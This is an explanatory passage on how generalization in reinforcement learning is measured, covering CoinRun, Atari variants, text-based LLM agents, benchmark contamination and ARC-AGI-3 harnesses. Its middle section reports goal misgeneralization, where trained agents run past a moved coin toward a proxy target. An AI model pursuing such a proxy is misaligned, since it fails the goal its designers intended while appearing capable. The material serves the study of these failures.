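Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with three squares on either side. The cheese is at one end, but the screen doesn't show which, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either end. Cheese is worth 10 points and each move subtracts 0.1, so the right choice returns 9.7 and the wrong one −0.3. The generator picks the side at random, and by chance the cheese is on the left in 15 of the 20 training levels. An agent that always goes left averages (15 × 9.7 − 5 × 0.3)/20 = 7.2 on those levels and 4.7 on new ones. The generalization gap is 2.5, but no policy could average more than 4.7 on new levels, because all the levels look the same to the agent.

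*The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) proposed excluding such cases by requiring that a single policy be optimal in every training and test environment. CoinRun's changing backgrounds satisfy this principle because they don't affect the best action. Simulated robot tasks can violate it if gravity or friction varies between environments. The robot often observes only the position and velocity of each joint, so a policy that uses only the current observation can't distinguish low gravity from high, although the two require different movements.

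A designer can restore the principle by adding the hidden value to what the agent observes. A memory also helps, because the agent can then work out the gravity from how its body responded to earlier actions. If the corridor episode continued after a wrong turn, an agent with a memory could check the left end, walk back and reach the cheese on the right in nine moves, for a return of 9.1. Its average would be 9.4, compared with 9.7 for an agent that knew the side in advance.

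Irpan and Song concede that a policy with the best average may be good enough in practice, even if it is not optimal in each environment. Packer and colleagues' agents, for example, coped fairly well with new physical parameters within their training range. A benchmark that breaks the principle can therefore still be useful, but testers should compare its scores with the best that an agent with the same information could achieve, which in the corridor is 4.7 rather than 9.7.

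A benchmark can also satisfy the principle without giving the agent enough information. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a map that shows exactly where the otters are. The robot can learn to read the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. If it then reads only 80% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would have worked better. Reading the map correctly is optimal in every zoo, but the robot can't learn to do so from a few maps.

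Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with pictures of clothing. The agent guessed a picture's label, losing a point for each wrong guess, until it was right. DQN learned to give one fixed answer for each picture, so when its answer for a new picture was wrong, it repeated that answer at every step. A variant that moved on to its next most likely label performed equally well in training but better on new pictures. Both recognized the pictures equally well, so the difference came entirely from what they did after a mistake. A low score on test levels can therefore reflect how an agent acts when it is unsure, as well as how much it has learned about the game.

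### States the agent never reaches

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, considered the usual separation of training and test sets misleading in reinforcement learning, because an agent's own behaviour determines what it trains on. They proposed testing agents in three kinds of state instead:

- **On-policy states** are those the trained agent regularly meets when it follows its policy from the usual start.
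- **Off-policy states** are those it could reach by behaving differently.
- **Unreachable states** are valid positions in the game that no behaviour can produce from the usual start.

In a single maze, the squares on the agent's usual route are on-policy states, and the other squares it could walk to are off-policy. States with the cheese somewhere else are unreachable. Testing an agent where it trained covers only on-policy states. Sticky actions and human starting points add off-policy states, but the agent may have visited these during training. With enough exploration, even an agent that stores a separate value for every state could do well there. Witty and colleagues therefore regarded success in unreachable states as the real evidence of generalization.

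They tested this in a rebuilt version of the Atari game Amidar, in which the player walks along the lines of a grid, scores for each new line segment and avoids five enemies. They trained an improved version of DQN on the normal game, then started it on boards that could never occur in normal play. In one example, filling in a single line segment in advance brought the player slightly closer to finishing the level, but the agent's reward fell to about a tenth. When they filled in one to four of the 88 segments or moved the player's starting position, the agent mostly stood still.

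The altered boards might simply have been harder, so Witty and colleagues also trained a new agent on each kind of change. These agents reached the following shares of the original agent's normal score:

| Change to the board | Score of an agent trained with the change |
|---|---|
| One line segment added | 94% |
| Player starts in a random place | 90% |
| One to four segments already filled in | 77% |
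| One enemy moved along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |

Agents could clearly learn the first four kinds of board, so difficulty alone can't explain a very low score on them. But in the last row, even an agent that had practised with enemies missing did badly, so the original agent's failure on those boards would be weak evidence about how well it generalizes.

This objection is strong against tests that only vary the play within one game, but weaker against a split between levels, because a new CoinRun level consists mostly of states that the agent could not have reached in its training levels. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) shows that some splits are less demanding than they look. In its Four Rooms task, a level consists of a starting square, a goal and the positions of the doorways. If a held-out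 level differs from a training level only in its starting square, the agent could have walked to that square in training, but if the doorways have moved, every state in the level is new. A tester who divides levels by seed may mix these two kinds of held-out level without noticing, although this is unlikely in a game with billions of varied levels.

The agent's behaviour can also create a shortcut within its training levels. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this *policy confounding*. In their example, a green or purple signal at the start of a maze indicates which of two goals at the far end is correct. Once the agent always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, it can infer the correct goal from its position and no longer needs to remember the signal. When the experimenters added ice that made agents slip onto the other path, the agents could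 no longer choose the correct goal.

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, tested two agents for a similar habit. A tile at the start of a wide corridor showed which way to turn at the end. In ordinary episodes, an agent with a memory and an agent without one both turned correctly at least 97% of the time. The experimenters then pushed each agent to the opposite wall halfway along the corridor. The agent with a memory still turned correctly in over 99% of episodes. The agent without one had been using the nearest wall as a reminder, and turned correctly in 11% of episodes after one kind of tile and 0.4% after the other. Neither more ordinary episodes nor new corridors in which the same habit worked would have revealed the difference.

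More varied experience during training can help an agent generalize. Witty and colleagues began each training episode with 50 random actions, which nearly doubled the agent's reward on the altered boards. Weltevrede and colleagues began episodes with a period of deliberate exploration, which improved scores on unseen levels in several benchmarks.

### The same generator or a different one

Testing an agent on new levels from the training generator shows whether what it learned holds across the levels that generator can produce, but gives no evidence about whether it would still hold if something the generator keeps constant were changed.

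Déletang and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that had to collect a reward in a square room. One had trained with the reward anywhere in the room, the other with the reward only in the southern part. When the reward was in the south during testing, the first agent succeeded in about 99% of episodes and the second in about 97%. When the experimenters moved the reward to the north, the first agent's success rate stayed at 99%, but the second agent's fell to 23%. The second agent's rate was 51% in the east and 71% in the west, so a single average over the whole room would not have shown where it failed.

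Levels made deliberately different from the training levels can expose this kind of weakness, but a failure on them has more possible causes. The new levels may be harder, or they may require information the agent never had. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* reduces the problem of added difficulty by making most of its altered Atari games easier. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stops moving whenever the ball travels towards the agent, and in one version of Freeway, the cars stand still. The table shows typical scores for three kinds of agent trained only on the original games.

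| Game | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, original | 19 | 18 | 9 |
| Pong, opponent stops moving | −15 | −15 | 6 |
| Freeway, original | 27 | 31 | 33 |
| Freeway, cars stand still | 0 | 8 | 35 |

In the original Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, and agents had learned to judge the ball's height from the paddle. They could no longer do this once the paddle stopped moving. IMPALA coped well with these two changes but lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that people also played in the experiments.

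About 130 people practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played both the original and the modified version. They scored higher on the modified version in 13 of the 15 games, which supports the claim that most of the changes made the games easier. But people already knew that a stationary car is easier to avoid than a moving one, whereas the agents knew only what they had learned from the original game. The comparison shows that the agents' skills were narrow, but it doesn't show that a better learner could have acquired broader skills from the same training.

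Even a good score on altered levels shows only that an agent can handle the changes the experimenters chose. If a set of altered games becomes a standard benchmark, designers may start fitting their agents to those changes, a risk acknowledged in the paper.

### Capable play towards the wrong place

Changing the levels can reveal an agent that still acts capably but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this *goal misgeneralization*. One of its examples is the maze agent that ran to the upper right corner instead of to the cheese.

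In the main experiment, the experimenters trained agents on CoinRun with PPO, using 100,000 levels and 200 million steps, with the coin in its usual place at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to a random accessible place. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The average score in such a test can misleadingly suggest partial success. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 altered levels. A program that chose randomly among moves and jumps to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its way. With so many levels, the difference is too large to be chance, but it probably arose because the agent avoided monsters and lava. When the agent missed the coin, it carried on to the right, and in one level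 it kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it.

The original experimenters also tested whether their agent was heading for the end wall or just moving right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent passed through and kept going all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet the agent's critic estimated the highest future reward for positions beside the wall. The policy and the critic had apparently learned different substitutes for the coin.

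Only an agent that has learned a skill can fail in this way. An agent that falls into the first pit reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level, so nobody can tell which it was heading for. According to the paper, the failure can occur only if the training levels are varied enough to teach robust skills and contain a *proxy*, something correlated with the reward in training but not in the test. The large, varied training sets that close the ordinary generalization gap in CoinRun therefore also make this failure possible.

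An ordinary held-out test can't detect the failure, for the same reason as in the cheese maze. If two policies π₁ and π₂, one heading for the coin and the other for the right-hand end, have equal returns on each level θ,

R(π₁, θ) = R(π₂, θ) for every θ the generator can produce,

then their averages are equal too, however many levels the test includes.

A little variety of the right kind in training helps a lot. When the experimenters placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often in the altered test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeated the CoinRun experiment, found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. The same amount of variety would be less useful in a test that reported only an average. If 2% of test levels had randomly placed coins and an agent missed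 41% of those, its overall score would fall by only 0.8 percentage points, so testers would have to report those levels separately to notice the problem.

One could object that the agent made no mistake, since its training never showed that the coin mattered more than the direction. The objection is most convincing for another maze experiment in the original paper, where the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training had not established whether colour or shape mattered, so the choice is wrong only if the designer wanted lines.

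CoinRun with the coin moved satisfies the principle of unchanged optimality, because going to the coin is optimal in both the training and the test levels. But the training levels alone don't show that this is the right policy. The failure may therefore not be a flaw in the learning algorithm, but a user who wants coins still has an agent that runs past them. Armstrong and colleagues supplied the missing information by having their program generate two possible goals and letting a person choose between them. After further training on altered levels with the chosen goal, the agent collected 71.70% of the coins, a clear but incomplete improvement.

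### Checking each step of the agent's path

Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, proposed in June 2026 to check an agent's progress at every step as well as its final result. Their method applies to series of related tasks. In one, a car has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and the start and goal shift by the same distance from each task to the next. A planning program first produces examples of successful and failed drives. The method then trains a neural network, the *certificate*, to give each state s in task number i a value C(s, i) that meets four conditions:

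1. The value is zero or higher in every safe state of the example drives.
2. It falls by more than a fixed amount ε at each step until the car reaches the goal.
3. It is higher at the end of one task than at the start of the next.
4. It is negative in every unsafe state, such as a collision.

If a drive starts at a value of 10 and ε is 1, the value can't fall for more than ten steps without becoming negative. A drive that meets the conditions must therefore reach the goal within ten steps without hitting the obstacle. This guarantee covers only the example drives. For a new agent, the tester counts how often its path violates the conditions. If the values along the path are 10, 8, 6, 6 and 3, the step from 6 to 6 is a violation. The tester can then look up where the car was at that moment, which an average return doesn't show.

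In the car experiments, Subramanian and colleagues trained several algorithms on five tasks and tested them on 15 others. They ran similar tests with simulated robot arms. Algorithms with fewer violations generally solved more of the unseen tasks. The scoring accounts for part of this agreement, because every step after a collision counts as a violation. It might also penalize an agent for a sensible detour if the certificate's value stopped falling along the way.

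The method needs good example drives that cover the whole range of tasks, and these aren't always available. It would probably miss the CoinRun failure if every example came from a level with the coin at the right-hand end. A certificate trained on those examples could learn to treat any movement to the right as progress, so an agent that ran past a moved coin would appear to be doing well.

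## Test environments for agents built on language models

An agent that learns CoinRun from scratch starts with random weights, so its first moves are little better than random play. Many researchers now start instead from a language model, a network that has already learned to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text, a stage called *pretraining*. To turn the model into an agent, a program describes the situation in words and the model writes an action, such as "open fridge". Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to make successful actions more likely. Because the pretraining text covers fridges and online shops, the model can often complete some tasks before reinforcement learning begins, so a tester can get an informative score in a new environment straight away.

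### Starting above chance

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used five text-based environments. In WebShop the agent looks for a product that fits a request, and in SearchQA it answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft it crafts items from the game Minecraft, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it follows instructions in a grid world. Before any reinforcement learning in these environments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, scored between 27 and 67 out of 100 in each.

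Xi and colleagues did not report scores for random play. An agent acting at random would probably score close to zero in ALFWorld, where it has to compose a valid command itself. It would probably score higher in BabyAI, which lists the valid actions at every step.

Even with a low floor, the model's own starting score is a second baseline that testers need. For a test environment outside the training set,

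transfer = average score after training − average score before training.

Training in WebShop raised the BabyAI score of the smaller 3B version of the model by only about 9 points, from 61.83 to 70.91, so the final score alone would overstate how much the training generalized.

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied how training an agent in one environment changed its success in others. They needed a model with a starting score above zero, and wrote that the initial policy "must exhibit non-trivial performance on all evaluation domains". Their model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had almost no success in two of their four environments. In WebShop, 20 steps of reinforcement learning raised its success rate to 34.4%. In SciWorld, a simulated laboratory, the rate stayed near zero even after extensive training, so they first had to train the model on expert demonstrations.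 That raised the rate to 18.0%, and reinforcement learning then added 20.2 percentage points.

### When every attempt fails

More training did not help in SciWorld because of how these methods learn. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt i gets an advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

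Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *LatentRevise* (2026) calls this the "zero-hit" case. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

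If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸. This is 17% when p is 20%, 92% when p is 1%, and over 99% when p is 0.1%. A model therefore learns from most of its groups if its success rate starts at 20%, but from almost none if it starts at 0.1%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a run on a task far beyond the model's ability, where the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps.

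Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, used four learning algorithms to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network of points to a particular tip. When the network had three branches of three points, the model succeeded about 20% of the time before training, and all four algorithms solved the task. With ten branches of ten points, the model never succeeded, either before training or with any of the four algorithms. Three of the algorithms included features meant to help when rewards are scarce, such as credit for intermediate steps. But two of these three estimate the value of a step from how often attempts succeed after it, so they also need some successes.

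The model did learn the hard task when the experimenters kept the same algorithm but mixed in an equal number of easier networks, with five branches of five points. Other easy examples didn't help. When the easy networks had two branches of five points, the model often explored only two branches of the large networks before answering. When they had five branches of two points, it learned to look up the answer directly and showed no sign of backtracking on harder networks.

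A model trained only on the five-by-five networks solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten ones. Training on the ten-by-ten networks alone had been useless, but they were an informative held-out test for an agent that had learned on easier ones. Procgen agents had similarly earned no reward when they trained on a single difficult level.

Partial credit can also get learning started. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming tasks on which the model never passed all the tests. Rewarding the model for the share of tests it passed let it start learning, and the experimenters could later reward only complete solutions.

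However, occasional rewards do not guarantee useful learning. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that in a simple case where a wrong line of reasoning gives the right answer half the time, a poor starting model can settle on it permanently. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) reports a related problem in Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), FrozenLake and Sudoku, which it treats as unlike the models' pretraining data. Reinforcement learning slightly raised the success rate of the agent's most likely attempt but lowered the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed. The agents probably became more consistent on tasks they could already solve but could solve fewer tasks overall, even with repeated attempts.

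### New tasks and new environments

In this research, an environment usually means a whole website or simulator, and a *task* is one request within it. A new task is therefore like a new CoinRun level, and a new environment is like a different game. Liu and colleagues call tests on new tasks *in-domain* and tests in new environments *cross-domain*, though the boundary is partly a matter of judgement. They count moving from Amazon to eBay as in-domain, although the websites differ, and moving from shopping to mathematics as cross-domain. They note that much of the evidence that reinforcement learning generalizes comes from in-domain tests.

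Xi and colleagues tested agents both within a single environment and across environments. Within WebShop, they trained the 7B model only on easy requests, and its score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. They then trained a separate agent in each of five environments and tested each agent in all five. The table shows the 7B model's scores, averaged over eight attempts at each task.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
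|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 |
| WebShop | 86.50 | 33.28 | 40.75 | 24.13 | 79.21 |
| SearchQA | 47.07 | 46.12 | 35.25 | 16.75 | 80.33 |
| TextCraft | 38.30 | 32.19 | 80.88 | 31.50 | 77.95 |
| ALFWorld | 34.31 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 92.00 | 72.91 |
| BabyAI | 10.25 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 28.13 | 88.79 |

The agents gained between 15 and 65 points in the environment they had trained in, but an average of only 3.44 points in the others. Without the tests in BabyAI, where the untrained model already did best, the average gain in an unfamiliar environment was about 1.7 points.

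Some skills carried over. Training in SearchQA added 18 points in WebShop, where Xi and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search bar. By contrast, training in BabyAI cut the WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. They attribute the drop to the agent's learned reliance on BabyAI's lists of valid actions. An agent trained in ALFWorld failed at SearchQA by repeating almost the same search, much as the picture-labelling agent had repeated its wrong answers.

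Liu and colleagues found weaker transfer. They trained for 150 steps in one environment, tested in the others, and repeated each experiment three times. These are the success rates, in percent, for agents that started from the model with 20 steps of practice in WebShop:

| Further training in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 |
| ALFWorld | 73.0 | 15.2 | 14.0 |
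| WebShop | 10.8 | 58.0 | 12.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | 48.5 |

All these agents had practised in WebShop, so their drop in performance there shows that they forgot much of a skill they had recently learned. The fall in ALFWorld from 25.8% to 10.8% is better evidence than the WebShop results that training in one environment can damage performance in another, because the agents had not trained in ALFWorld.

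The two studies found opposite effects for the same pair of environments. In Xi and colleagues' experiment with the 7B model, training in ALFWorld raised the WebShop score by nearly 6 points, but in Liu and colleagues' experiment it more than halved the WebShop success rate. Transfer evidently depends on more than the choice of training and test environments. The studies used different base models and measured WebShop performance differently, so the results can't show which difference mattered.

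Liu and colleagues reduced the damage by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent read during training. With this change, the WebShop-trained agent scored 17.8% in ALFWorld instead of 10.8%, though its success in Sokoban fell slightly. The method resembles covering parts of the CoinRun screen with coloured rectangles.

A second set of experiments repeated the first with the model that had learned from demonstrations. All 12 scores outside the environment used for reinforcement learning fell, by about 4 points on average. But the demonstration stage had included material from three of the four environments, so most of these tests used environments the model had already seen, though not during reinforcement learning. The agents kept more of their skill in the environments from the demonstration stage. For example, Sokoban training lowered WebShop success from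 38.3% to 34.0%, compared with a fall from 34.4% to 15.0% in the first set of experiments.

### What a model may already have seen

Liu and colleagues knew what their demonstration data contained. Pretraining data is much harder to check because it can include a large part of the public web. If a benchmark's tasks are public, the pretraining data may include solutions to them, a problem known as *contamination*.

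*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports nearly perfect scores on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games with no instructions. Two of the models tested, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, came out after the games became public. The experimenters removed the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers, but acknowledged that a model might still recognize a game from its appearance or behaviour. They therefore concluded only that agents' scores on the public games had little room left to rise.

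The benchmark's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives evidence that a model was already familiar with the benchmark's two predecessors, which consist of puzzles on coloured grids. Models receive the colours as numbers. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. The model had almost certainly seen puzzles in this format before, but this does not show that it had memorized any particular test puzzle.

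Training can also prepare a model for a private test that no one has leaked. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the results. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this has happened with earlier versions of its ARC-AGI benchmark, whether deliberately or not. CoinRun agents had closed their generalization gap in a similar way, but the foundation considers such training a shortcut because it wants to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Whether the training counts as overfitting depends on the range of problems the score is supposed to represent.

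Public tasks do not always inflate scores. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that combines several kinds of reasoning, compared results on its public and private questions for 47 model configurations. The two sets of ability estimates were nearly equal, with a correlation of about 0.97, and no model did much better on the public questions than on the private ones.

### Games that stay hidden

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that, for the previous version of the benchmark, the foundation already accepted record scores only on its private and semi-private tasks. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. Half of the hidden games are semi-private and used to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. The other half are fully private and reserved for a competition in which programs run offline. This revives the secret methodology of 2011, with the foundation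 as the trusted third party.

The hidden games have different rules from the public ones, so that practice on imitations of the public games helps less. They are also harder, which would normally make a low score difficult to interpret. The foundation therefore had ten members of the public try each game and kept a game only if at least two people completed it without having seen it before. It also checked random play, which was supposed to win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, although it can do better on the deliberately easy opening levels.

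An agent has to discover a game's rules and goal by playing, and the score for each completed level depends on how many actions this takes:

level score = (h / a)²,

where h is the number of actions a fairly efficient human player needed on a first attempt and a is the agent's number. The formula also limits the credit for beating the human player. An agent that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 scores 25%, so a low average can reflect slow play as well as unfinished levels.

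The model's weights stay fixed during the test, but the agent can learn the rules from what it has seen so far. The test therefore resembles the helicopter competition more than a zero-shot test in CoinRun.

Scores on the hidden games rose quickly in 2026. The best model at the launch in March scored 0.50%. By July the record was 7.78%, and The Decoder later reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* announced a score of 62.7% under the standard arrangement, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. When the software also preserved the model's internal reasoning between moves, the score was 99.9%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the results that the foundation released on December 4:

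| Model | Standard arrangement | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

At launch, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, too close to zero to show much about their relative ability. Less than six months later, one model scored near the maximum when its earlier reasoning was preserved. The standard setup, which does not preserve that reasoning, still separates the leading models, but their scores partly reflect how well they cope with losing it.

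Keeping the ARC-AGI-3 games secret protects against contamination, but scores still depend on the surrounding software as well as the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* made this point about GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. The two settings preserved the model's reasoning and condensed long histories.

This software, often called a *harness*, also gives designers a new way to overfit. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with the harness. Without it, the model scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. The designers reran games with low scores and kept the better result, and they reported no score on hidden games, so how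 much of the harness's advantage carries over to those games is unknown.

The foundation tested this kind of transfer by hiring researchers to design harnesses around three public games, then running the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The foundation concluded that success on familiar games does not carry over to new ones. However, neither of these games was among the three used for design, so the example shows uneven transfer rather than none.

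Tufa Labs won the offline competition with a score of 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. It used an open language model that tested guesses about each game with short series of actions and saved the confirmed rules in files. The entry did not train any weights on the test games.

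Even these results can't be used to measure a generalization gap, because outsiders rarely know which environments a commercial model trained in. The public games are a poor substitute for those environments, since they are easier than the hidden games and the model may not have trained on them. Results on the hidden games can show that an agent copes with unfamiliar rules, but not how much worse it performs than in its training environments.
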